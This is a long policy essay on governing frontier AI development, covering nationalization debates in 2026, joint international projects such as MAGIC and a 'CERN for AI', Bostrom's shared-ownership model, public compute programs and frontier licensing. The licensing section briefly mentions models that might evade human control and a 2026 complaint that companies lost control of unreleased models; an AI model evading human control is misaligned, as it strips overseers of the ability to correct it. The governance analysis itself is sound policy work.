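Their claim about inspections has held up less well. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. It works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous data centers that satellites could spot. But the largest data centers now serve commercial laboratories, some of which openly want to build superintelligence. Satellite images can show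 the building but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or train a dangerous model, so inspectors would need access to the chips or the staff. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledged that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or make it much more efficient.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster would make war less likely. She says most of the danger comes from the long period when nobody knows how close AGI is, because governments may miscalculate, and that faster development would shorten this period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that speed already leads developers to cut corners, which could end in accidents, misuse or war. On Katzke and Futerman's premises, knowing how close AGI is could also be dangerous,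 because a rival has the most reason to attack once it can see that it is about to lose.

None of this rules out a national project meant to go slowly, since Katzke and Futerman argue against racing. A country with one project might find it easier to keep a treaty than a country with five competing laboratories, because inspectors would have only one organization to watch. Hastings-Woodhouse's verification team would fit such a project well.

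### The debate in 2026

In 2026 nationalization became a common subject in Silicon Valley, often for reasons that had little to do with safety. Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, warned at a technology summit in March that companies should cooperate with the Trump administration or expect the government to nationalize them, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Uses Slur to Describe People* (2026). He thought the public would not tolerate an industry that took away office jobs and refused to help the military. Karp had a business interest in the matter, because Palantir had built Anthropic's Claude into its systems and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon threatened Palantir's business, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*. By June he was predicting full nationalization within two years, according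 to The Next Web's *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026).

Sam Altman was more sympathetic to the idea. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quoted him as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project".

Adam Thierer made the case against a national project in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposed both outright government ownership and softer arrangements such as government stakes, because officials would choose which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He argued that economies discover which ideas work through competition, and he preferred broad taxes and general regulations. This is a serious objection to a project meant to produce better AI, but it is weaker against the safety case, whose supporters want dangerous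 work to go more slowly and would accept some loss of innovation.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed nationalization as a rescue. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they blamed the market itself, and argued that its incentives had captured both companies despite their founders' intentions. They wanted models that served democratic values instead of profits. But their proposal depended on investors losing interest, and Anthropic's share sale in November showed that investors were still interested.

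The debate reached Italy in September, when the Five Star Movement, a populist party, called for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from the power of big technology companies. The columnist Beppe Severgnini argued in Corriere della Sera that nationalizing AI was possible and necessary. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objected that the party had confused state ownership with technological sovereignty (national control over data and security), which private Italian or European companies could also provide. Italy has no laboratory comparable to OpenAI, so its government would have to build or buy a model before it could run one. The same article reported that Karp suspected OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to welcome government involvement because they wanted protection from copyright lawsuits and financial trouble.

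The US government has done much less to create a national project than the talk of one would suggest. Several senators have proposed bills, but these would only have federal agencies study "potential nationalization". In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of his predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of his political ones were not. The AI laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create a project. It had even loosened its export controls. However, Aschenbrenner's deadline of 2027 or 2028 had not yet passed.

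## Jointly run international projects

In a joint project, several states would own or govern one frontier laboratory together. A national project ends the race between laboratories at home but leaves the race between countries, and may make it worse. A joint project could end both if its member countries also gave up their other frontier AI projects.

The risk depends heavily on that condition. In the earlier example, three American laboratories and one Chinese laboratory race with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If all four merge into a joint project, nobody is left to race. If governments instead start a joint project and leave the four laboratories running, there are five teams and the risk rises to 60 percent. That figure overstates the risk if the new project is unusually careful or does only safety research, but it shows why the main question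 about any joint project is whether it would replace private frontier work or run alongside it.

### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Most of these proposals are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Its members share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone. According to GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017.

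The name "CERN for AI" now covers very different plans. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used it. Some backers want a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, some want an international institute that tests models for safety, and some mainly want more computing power for Europe. Others want countries to build frontier models together. Only this last plan could replace the commercial laboratories, and only if governments stopped them from continuing separately.

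Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has long liked the idea. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. He answered "I think so", and said it had always been his dream that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. His support for a pause was conditional on the other companies' agreement, which would be hard to get.

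### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes the most complete replacement of existing frontier laboratories. Its consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set limit, so every frontier laboratory would have to stop its own. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Sanders bill.

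Cloud companies already track the size of customers' training runs, so members would order them to refuse any run above the limit. Because developers can also buy their own chips, members would keep a register of advanced chips and cut off supplies to countries that cheated or stayed out. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a worldwide compute cap, so that the consortium's researchers could work without being drawn into a race.

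Researchers at the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would start by looking for new designs that they could prove safe and that matched existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, rather than by building bigger models. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the designs more capable. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence such designs are possible. They also expect safe designs to perform worse. In an open market, customers would choose the more capable system, but a laboratory with no rivals could accept the lower performance.

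The site would be cut off from the internet and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaking secrets. Member countries would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would share the income from those too. This resembles a windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to share its gains, except that states would make the promise and no company would be left to break it.

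Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether their plan is politically feasible or what laws it would need. They imagine the United States and a few other countries each imposing a moratorium and later turning these into a treaty. One of their precedents is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But the chemical industry had substitutes to sell. A laboratory told to stop frontier work could still sell narrow AI products, such as software that reads medical scans, but these would earn far too little to justify what its investors have paid.

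Some proposals for jointly run international projects cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as a precedent for secrecy. It is a poor precedent, because Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the bomb.

Secrecy also conflicts with wide membership, which makes the ban more effective but exposes the research to more people. Hausenloy and colleagues propose letting all countries join the ban and share the benefits, with only a few taking part in the most advanced work. A country outside that group would give up its own AI program in return for a share of the benefits from work it wasn't allowed to see. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept this if it were left out.

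### Brundage's gradual merger

Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, wants to reach a similar end without starting from a ban. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"*, describes a small coalition of companies and countries that would grow as it moved through four steps:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centers.
2. Speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for building AI well beyond human level.
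3. Carry out the plan, pooling computing power, engineers and trade secrets.
4. Spread the results around the world, often as weaker versions of the best model.

Security comes before pooling because pooled discoveries would otherwise be stolen. In the first two steps, the laboratories would still compete but would cooperate on things they all need. They might test each other's models, or share a data center's guards and power supply while keeping their chips separate. In the third step, they would merge much of their frontier work. Brundage expects AI to advance faster then, and calls this step the most dangerous if nobody takes care. He hopes that by then the project would be so far ahead that it could take its time without a small rival catching up, even one that dropped every precaution.

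The project would therefore work alongside the AI labs at first and eventually replace them in developing the most advanced AI, though Brundage would leave companies the work they do better, such as making chips. He thinks companies might join because they fear governments will otherwise nationalize them or regulate them out of existence. Countries might join to get access to the technology, to have a say in its use, and to worry less about their rivals' military AI.

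Brundage says he doesn't know how the project should handle military uses, and he concedes that the United States and China have little or no trust in each other. The third step looks like the weakest point even among American companies. A laboratory would give up little by sharing safety tests, but merging its secrets and computing power would mean giving up most of what its shareholders paid for. It could take the benefits of the first two steps and then refuse the third.

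### The European plan

The most detailed cost estimate is in *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The report puts the cost of a European institution at €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. The think tank noted elsewhere that this is about a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the European Union's seven-year research fund.

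The institution's own teams would do the sensitive work, and program directors would have wide freedom to fund universities and companies, on the model of ARPA, the American defense agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Member governments would keep final control. One expert board would check that the work served the institution's mission, and another would monitor how it scaled up and released models. The first members would be EU countries and close partners, such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and they would use an existing EU legal form, the joint undertaking. Governments and companies would both fund the institution, which could earn more by licensing its technology and renting out computing power.

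The Centre for Future Generations' plan would leave every American and Chinese laboratory in place. Its main aims are to make Europe richer and more secure and to develop AI that Europeans can trust. The Centre wants the institution to be able to advance the state of the art one day, which would make it another competitor. The institution might still improve safety if other developers adopted its research on making models reliable and understandable.

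The three-year budget also looks low now, at about half of what Anthropic must pay for purchases and leases within a single year. The Centre for Future Generations argued that the richest developer would not necessarily win, citing DeepSeek, which had built a strong model with relatively few resources. That may be right, but a laboratory that follows the leaders on a small budget has little influence over how carefully they work.

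European supporters also disagree about what to copy from CERN. The EU's chief scientific advisers proposed a more decentralized institute, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, want a single large site under a binding treaty. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they stress that CERN takes only public money, to keep private interests out of its decisions. The Centre for Future Generations' plan would not meet that standard.

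### Bostrom's case for keeping corporations

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) tentatively argues against replacing the market. Nick Bostrom had earlier proposed the principle behind the windfall clause and helped write the original race model.

Under Bostrom's model, one or more corporations would develop AGI, and people, companies and governments anywhere could buy shares. Each corporation's host country would regulate it and could forbid a dangerous product or halt development, but would promise not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes on it. Bostrom thinks the industry is already roughly like this, so much of his advice is to resist proposals, such as nationalization, that would move it further from this model.

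Bostrom also sketches a version with a single American company. Anyone could buy its basic shares, which would carry one vote each. Shares with ten or a thousand votes might be reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accepted common rules on responsible AI. No country could own more than perhaps 20 percent. The government could subsidize the company, hold back its competitors and let it buy them. This would end competition between American laboratories as thoroughly as a national project would, while keeping ownership private. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

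He gives three reasons for preferring shares to a new institution. Property law is old and well tested, whereas nobody knows how a body invented for AGI would behave under pressure. Wide ownership would give powerful people at home and abroad a reason to protect the project, and might make rival countries less eager to race or sabotage it. The share plan could also start at once, because existing companies and investors would probably accept it.

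The race model gives some support to the point about rivals. Suppose two countries each have one laboratory, and enmity and μ are both 1, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If each country owns 20 percent of the other's laboratory, the winner gets 0.8 and the loser 0.2. Enmity falls to 0.75 and the risk falls to 33 percent. But this works only if the countries are competing for money. Dividends won't reassure a government that fears losing its military independence. Bostrom concedes that shareholding would not make America's rivals give up their own projects now, and might only reduce their urgency or scale.

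His comparison with the alternatives comes down to this:

| Model | Owners | Main source of money | Main drawback, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Its taxpayers | Nearly everyone else in the world has no stake |
| CERN | Member governments | Their taxpayers | Slow to set up and hard to keep secret |
| Intelsat | Member governments, roughly in proportion to what they invest and use | Governments, which earn a return | Needs a treaty and a great deal of public money |
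| Open global investment | Anyone who can afford shares | Private investors and existing public funds | Poor people have very little influence |

Intelsat was an international consortium that built a satellite communications network. The United States dominated it at first, but other members gained power over time. The Soviet Union and its allies still built a rival network. To Bostrom, this shows that a joint project doesn't remove competitors unless governments also forbid them. The same is true of his own model.

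Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If shares were distributed as stock ownership is today, the coefficient would be about 0.90 to 0.92. It would be slightly higher, at 0.96, for a project owned equally by all Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's people. A laboratory owned equally by the citizens of the United States and China would be more equal than either, at about 0.79. Bostrom accepts that a CERN for AI might be fairer than a national project, so his case against it has to rest on speed, secrecy and political feasibility.

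He says that if governments ever became willing to close their own projects in favor of a CERN for AI, they might do the same for a corporation in which they held shares. But he concedes that they might be more willing to give way to a joint body than to an American company. This is a large concession, because having only one AGI project in the world would require China to give up its own, and a treaty organization seems much more likely to achieve that than a company listed in New York.

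Bostrom compares his model with three alternatives and explains what he thinks is wrong with each, so he doesn't take the market for granted. Critics who complain that AI safety does could still cite his model as evidence, because it favors corporations partly on the grounds that corporations and their investors would agree to it.

Anthropic's share sale moved the industry closer to Bostrom's model, since far more people can now buy a share of a leading laboratory's profits, though they don't gain much control over it. The Sanders bill would be the kind of seizure that Bostrom wants governments to rule out.

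### Whether to build or inspect

Some safety advocates think that a joint laboratory of any kind is a distraction, because the main problem is that nobody enforces limits on AI and more research won't change that. They want governments to agree on red lines that no developer may cross, then set up an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They argue that a laboratory operating alongside the companies would not change the companies' incentives, and that replacing the companies with a laboratory would require a ban and inspectors anyway.

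This objection is strong against the European plan, at least as a safety measure. It is weaker against MAGIC, whose designers put the ban first and regard inspection as a possible complement. A joint laboratory could also give countries something in return for accepting inspection, which red lines alone don't offer. In a design published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), only countries that agreed to verifiable rules on computing could import large numbers of advanced chips. A joint facility would train the frontier models and share them with members under the inspectorate's supervision.

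If governments can set up only an inspectorate or a joint laboratory at first, the inspectorate looks like the better choice. It would be useful even if nobody ever built the laboratory, whereas a laboratory without an inspectorate would just be another competitor in AI development. An inspectorate would also require less of the companies. Altman and Hassabis have both called for a body like the IAEA, which would let their laboratories keep operating.

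### Speed, staff and secrets

Bostrom doubts that an international project could match the pace of a company. Physicists were discussing a European laboratory by 1949, but CERN's first accelerator didn't start until 1957, and the leader in AI can change within months. Public institutions also often struggle to match company salaries. The Centre for Future Generations proposes an institution that would offer competitive salaries, with a legal form chosen partly to avoid the hiring restrictions that have hampered other European bodies.

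MAGIC is meant to be slow, which would matter less once a ban left it with no rivals. But before then, the laboratories would continue at full speed while diplomats negotiated. MAGIC might also struggle to recruit. Its designers expect unmatched equipment to attract the best researchers, but they would also forbid those researchers from doing similar work elsewhere after leaving.

Leaks are a more serious problem for a joint AI project than for physicists, who publish their results. Staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, could steal a model before anyone had made it safe. A ban on large training runs would not help much afterward, since running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training one. Even safety research could do harm if it leaked. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model might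 make the largest models much more powerful. Because of these risks, Brundage would begin with security and try dividing the technical secrets among staff so that no one person could take them all. He worries that dividing them too much would make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

### Control of the project

Like a national project, an international project with no competitors would concentrate power, although no single president would command it. To address this, Brundage proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading out the decisions about it. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves and how much risk to accept. More parties would have to approve the most important decisions. People chosen at random would make some decisions, because a country with a secret AI program might otherwise use its vote to delay the project while its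 own program caught up.

Voting rights give the other members little protection if the host country can seize the laboratory by force. Bostrom suggests a technical safeguard for his corporation that would work equally well for a joint laboratory. Each participating country would hold a cryptographic key, and the data centers would run only while enough countries kept sending signals. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the machines down. This would make a seizure less rewarding, but it would not stop a host that had already copied the model to other machines or whose engineers found a way to remove the safeguard.

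### What governments have paid for

Governments have so far paid for computers and research grants. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since applied the comparison to its AI Gigafactories, a planned series of supercomputers, and to AI for Science, which Hoos and Irgens describe as largely a bundle of research grants. They argue that neither resembles CERN, because both lack a treaty, independence from the Commission and a single site. Switzerland has launched a network, ICAIN, that also uses the comparison, according to GCSP.

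The EU's smaller AI Factories came before the gigafactories. The Centre for Future Generations calculated that €400 million, the most the EU would spend on computing for one AI Factory, could buy about 5,000 leading chips, at a time when OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. *Compute for Good*, a report on Europe's public supercomputers, recommended using the AI Factories to test what a CERN for AI might look like.

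New plans continue to appear, including a blueprint for multinational AI development by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. But by late 2026 no group of governments appears to have funded a joint frontier laboratory, and no government has offered to stop its own companies' frontier work to make room for one.

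## Public AI models and public computing power

A public option requires much less of governments than a joint laboratory. The state pays for AI models or computing power that eligible people and institutions may use, and private laboratories carry on as before. Several governments are already trying this, nearly always at a small fraction of the leading laboratories' scale.

Governments usually build infrastructure where private companies have left a gap, but the World Economic Forum's *Public AI infrastructure* (2025) compares public AI to a second railroad network alongside the existing one. How public AI would affect private AI depends on which parts of the infrastructure the government builds.

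### Computing power, models and access

Public chips and data centers make it cheaper to enter the market. A university team or startup that can't afford a private cloud could use them to train a model or test someone else's.

A public model gives users an alternative to companies' models. If anyone can use a decent one for free, a company can charge only for what its own model does better.

Access services include web portals, hosting and training. Most people couldn't run a large model even if they were allowed to download it. These services change who can use AI, but not necessarily who makes it. In June 2026 California's governor announced that state agencies could use Anthropic's Claude at half price, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). That widened access and gave Anthropic a large customer.

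*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal, sets a stricter standard. It calls for the government to own and run data centers, organize public data, develop models, hire many more technical staff and regulate private AI companies like utilities. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) treats publicness as a matter of degree. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Public AI White Paper*, the degree depends on how open a system is, whether it serves a public purpose and whether the public controls it. Most existing programs do better on public purpose than on public control.

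### What governments have built so far

The main American program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers and teachers with computing power, data and models that other organizations supply. NSF says the program has more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026).

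The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a lasting operations center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The money pays for management and coordination but not research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR therefore still relies on others for its chips. Sitaraman and Pascal criticized it in 2024 as "not truly public" for this reason. Senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law, MeriTalk reported.

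California's CalCompute would be more public than NAIRR, but it has not been built. It first appeared in SB 1047, a failed AI safety bill, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A 2025 law, SB 53, revived it and requires the plan for CalCompute to include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform". According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the CalCompute provision takes effect only when the legislature provides money.

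StateScoop reported that the legislature left CalCompute out of the 2026 budget, so an independent group formed its own consortium with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency. The group is surveying California's existing computing power, and its report is due on January 1, 2027. The University of California Academic Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a campus technology official suggesting an alternative to state ownership, in which companies could build the system while the university supplied data and training for models.

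In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing center released Apertus, a model whose larger version has 70 billion weights. Anyone can download it, and the developers also published their training data and methods, which the leading laboratories keep secret. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which implies about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is six times the limit MAGIC proposes for everyone outside its consortium, and a little below the threshold in the Sanders bill.

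The developers estimated that training would take about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip per hour, this would cost $18 million to $27 million. A small country can afford to train a useful model, though not one that competes with the best.

The European Union has the largest plan. In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, data centers where companies, universities and public bodies could train and run models. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reported up to €10 billion in public funding and an expected €20 billion or more in private investment. Consortia that include private firms would build the sites, and the EU and member states would buy computing time on them. By Sieker and colleagues' criteria, this would give the public weaker control than ownership would.

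Much of the €10 billion is not yet certain. The EU could grant up to €500 million to each of four smaller sites and €1 billion to each of three larger ones, for a total of €5 billion, which member states would match. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, noted that only about €1 billion was committed, the total of the EU's first-phase grants. Bidding closed on November 12, 2026. The EU expects to choose the winners by early 2027. It expects construction to start that year and each site to be running within 18 months of its contract being signed.

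### The difference in scale

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, was the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to the research group Epoch AI. *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) lists JUPITER, a publicly funded machine in Germany, among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. Owners of private AI data centers mostly don't enter them in the ranking. JUPITER draws about 16 megawatts, so Colossus 2 is about 60 times larger by power. The Swiss team estimated that training Apertus would take about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which Colossus 2 could use in a little over five hours.

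The gigafactories would narrow the gap. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, each smaller site must have three times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI Factory in the second phase, and each larger site at least four times as many. If the benchmark is JUPITER, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, the seven sites would together hold at least 576,000. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would need about 1,150 megawatts. The seven sites, finished around the end of the decade, would together be slightly larger than one American site was in 2026, and they would serve many customers instead of one laboratory.

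The American program is much further behind. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, NSF's five-year award for NAIRR would cover about 17 hours. The NSF office that funds most of the agency's research computing had $249 million in fiscal 2025, according to an NSF presentation (2026), which would cover about five days.

### Why advocates want it

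Sitaraman and Pascal's main argument for public AI is that it would make the government less dependent on private companies. They cite Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network let him affect American policy in the war in Ukraine. A government that buys all its AI from a few firms may have to accept their prices and conditions, or may lose a service because an executive disagrees with its policy. With its own staff and computers, the government could do the work itself or judge more accurately what companies were selling.

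They also argue that companies neglect public goods such as safety research because there is little money in them. To do this research well, they write, the government needs its own capacity to build and test frontier models, which independent researchers could use too. If a model turns out to be dangerous, they would rather public employees encountered it first, in a classified facility, than corporate engineers under pressure to release it. In support, they cite the government's long experience with nuclear weapons and disease samples.

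The Public AI Network's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) focuses on access and says societies should create AI for the common good, not just consume it. An earlier version, *Public AI* (2024), argues that some AI capabilities are so important for taking part in public life that everybody should have affordable access to them. Jackson's *Expanding Access to Public AI Models* (2024) compares public AI to a utility, which charges users enough to cover its costs and reinvests its revenue in the networks it depends on. *White Paper on Public AI*, by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, objects that a few companies control the best models with little public oversight, and that viable public alternatives hardly exist.

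In Europe the usual argument is sovereignty. The EU's technology commissioner called the gigafactories "key to our technological sovereignty", although they will run on American chips. Some Californians argue similarly. The UC CalCompute Coalition has claimed that the 2026 conflict with Iran, which made commercial data centers military targets, strengthened the case for CalCompute.

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency made safety the central argument for CalCompute, recommending it as a place where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. A surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verifiers would fund it. Daniel Romo, who directs the CalCompute consortium, supported the idea but told StateScoop that safety was "such a small aspect" of what his group wanted, which was mainly to give communities some control over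 the technology. Other advocates also tend to have aims besides safety. Sitaraman and Pascal take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but it is one of several reasons they give, and most others would want public AI even if the technology posed no such risk.

### One more racer

Sitaraman and Pascal write that public AI would "complement – not prevent, preclude, or crowd out –" private investment. That makes it easier to win support for the proposal, but the race would continue, and a public laboratory that trained frontier models would be another competitor in it. If it behaved like the four laboratories in the earlier example, it would raise the risk of disaster from 50 to 60 percent, just as a joint project running alongside them would.

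A more favorable assumption is that the public laboratory always chooses complete safety, while the four private ones keep their safety at 0.5. If its capability comes from the same range as theirs, it wins only 0.6 percent of the time, because it loses a whole point by choosing complete safety. The risk then falls only to 49.7 percent. If the government gives it enough extra resources to raise its capability by one point, it wins 69 percent of the time and the risk falls to 15 percent. A careful public laboratory can make this race much safer, but only if the government makes it far more capable than its private rivals. No government has proposed spending anything like that much on a public option.

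Sitaraman and Pascal's hope that public employees would encounter dangerous models first has the same weakness. It requires the government to be ahead of every company, and the surest way to achieve that is to restrict the companies. A public laboratory also might not be careful. Sitaraman and Pascal want the United States to stay at the forefront of AI partly to compete with China, and they describe the effort as a "sprint", so a public laboratory could come under as much pressure to hurry as a private one.

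Public computing power can add competitors to the AI race even if the government never trains a model. National Compute, a private company that pools capacity from several suppliers, planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to a federal science program, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*. That is almost three times NSF's award for NAIRR. One of the company's founders said there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. People worried about race dynamics should not want that many frontier laboratories, though cheap computing for researchers is unlikely to produce them.

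### Too far behind to discipline anyone

A public laboratory that stays well behind the frontier avoids this danger, but it may have little influence on the companies. Advocates hope that a public model will set a standard private firms must match. This could work for customers who value openness more than capability, but not for those who need the best available programming model. A hospital or court, for example, might choose a model like Apertus because it can find out what went into the training data, and companies that wanted its business might then have to disclose more.

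Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, replied to Sitaraman and Pascal in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024). He wrote that government papers on AI often contain ideas six months out of date, which he called an eternity in the industry. The EU announced its gigafactories in February 2025 and the first will probably open in 2028 or later, while the lead in AI has changed hands several times over shorter periods.

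By lowering prices, a public model could also either weaken or strengthen the pressure on companies to race. A free model that can do most ordinary work would reduce the profits from selling AI, and so the reward for winning. But companies would then earn money only from abilities the free model lacked, and the closer the free model came to matching theirs, the sooner they would need to release something better.

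### Uses that would ease the race

A public option would probably do most for safety by reducing how much capability laboratories give up when they take precautions. In the race model, halving this loss for a given level of safety has the same effect as doubling μ, which halved the risk in the earlier case of two teams that each knew only their own capability. Public researchers could work on methods for reducing the loss and give the results to every developer. They would need strong models to study but would not have to build the strongest ones themselves.

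The effect of public computing power on AI safety depends on who gets to use it. Bruch lists making AI more understandable, secure and trustworthy among the goals of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), along with speeding up AI research and training more people to do it. A program could reserve a share of its chips for safety work and refuse applicants who want to train new frontier models. California's SB 53 already requires the CalCompute report to recommend a process for choosing users and projects, so the legislature could write such conditions into the program when funding it.

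Outside testers need access to private models as well as chips. A researcher with 10,000 public chips still can't examine the weights of a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Companies might cooperate, but a tester who relies on their goodwill and donated computing power is not very independent. California's plan would be much stronger if the law gave approved testers a right to examine private models.

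A public model could also make it easier for a government to stop a private one. If hospitals, courts and tax offices all depend on Claude, officials will hesitate to suspend it even when they have good reason to. A public model that is a year or two behind might keep essential services running during the suspension. Sitaraman and Pascal present dependence as a national security problem, but their argument applies equally to a safety pause. The government would have to reserve enough computing power to run the public model for everyone who needed it, and each agency would have to test it as a replacement before an emergency.

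## Licenses for frontier developers

Frontier licensing would require developers to get a government's permission before they train or release certain models, whereas a public model or a public stake leaves them free to go ahead unless somebody stops them. Supporters usually want licensing for safety, but it also affects how many companies can compete, because getting a license takes time and money and some applicants will fail.

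### From application to refusal

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, contains the most detailed early licensing design. It compares frontier AI to aviation, drug manufacturing and banking, where companies must follow safety rules, report regularly to the government and get permission before they start operating.

A licensing law first has to define which models it covers. Anderljung and colleagues had in mind general-purpose models that might be able to, for example, evade human control or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they suggested starting with models above some very large amount of training compute. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a law.

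In Senate testimony in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed licensing and testing for the "development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities", The Washington Times (2023) reported. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would have required licenses for general-purpose models like GPT-4 and for models with high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). A small company selling face-matching software might therefore have needed a license too.

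An applicant would then have to show that it met safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues would expect a developer to have good security against theft, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment of the planned run before training began. Before release, the developer would test the model for dangerous capabilities, check whether people could control it, and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether the developer could release the model freely, only with safeguards, or not at all. The developer would have to repeat the assessment if it later learned something important about what the model could do.

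Anderljung and colleagues didn't say which agency should decide. Altman wanted a new one. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent oversight body that could audit companies seeking licenses, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

A developer that broke the rules could lose its license. Anderljung and colleagues also considered fines, public announcements of violations, and barring a company from the market. S. 2938, a 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket. Developers could not deploy such a model without taking part in a federal testing program, and the text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. For a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a year of minimum fines would be about 0.5 percent of annual revenue. A rich laboratory could treat the fine as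 a business expense unless courts went far above the minimum.

### Training, release or the company

A government could license a training run, a release or the company itself. Other industries have versions of all three:

| What needs permission | Precedent | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Possessing certain dangerous pathogens | The regulator must judge a model that doesn't exist yet |
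| Releasing a model | Selling a new drug | The developer may already be using the model, or thieves may have copied it |
| Being a frontier developer | Running a bank | A newcomer below the threshold may train something dangerous |

Release licenses are the most familiar type, but Anderljung and colleagues thought they might not be enough, partly because developers use models internally before selling them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A release license would not have covered those models at the time.

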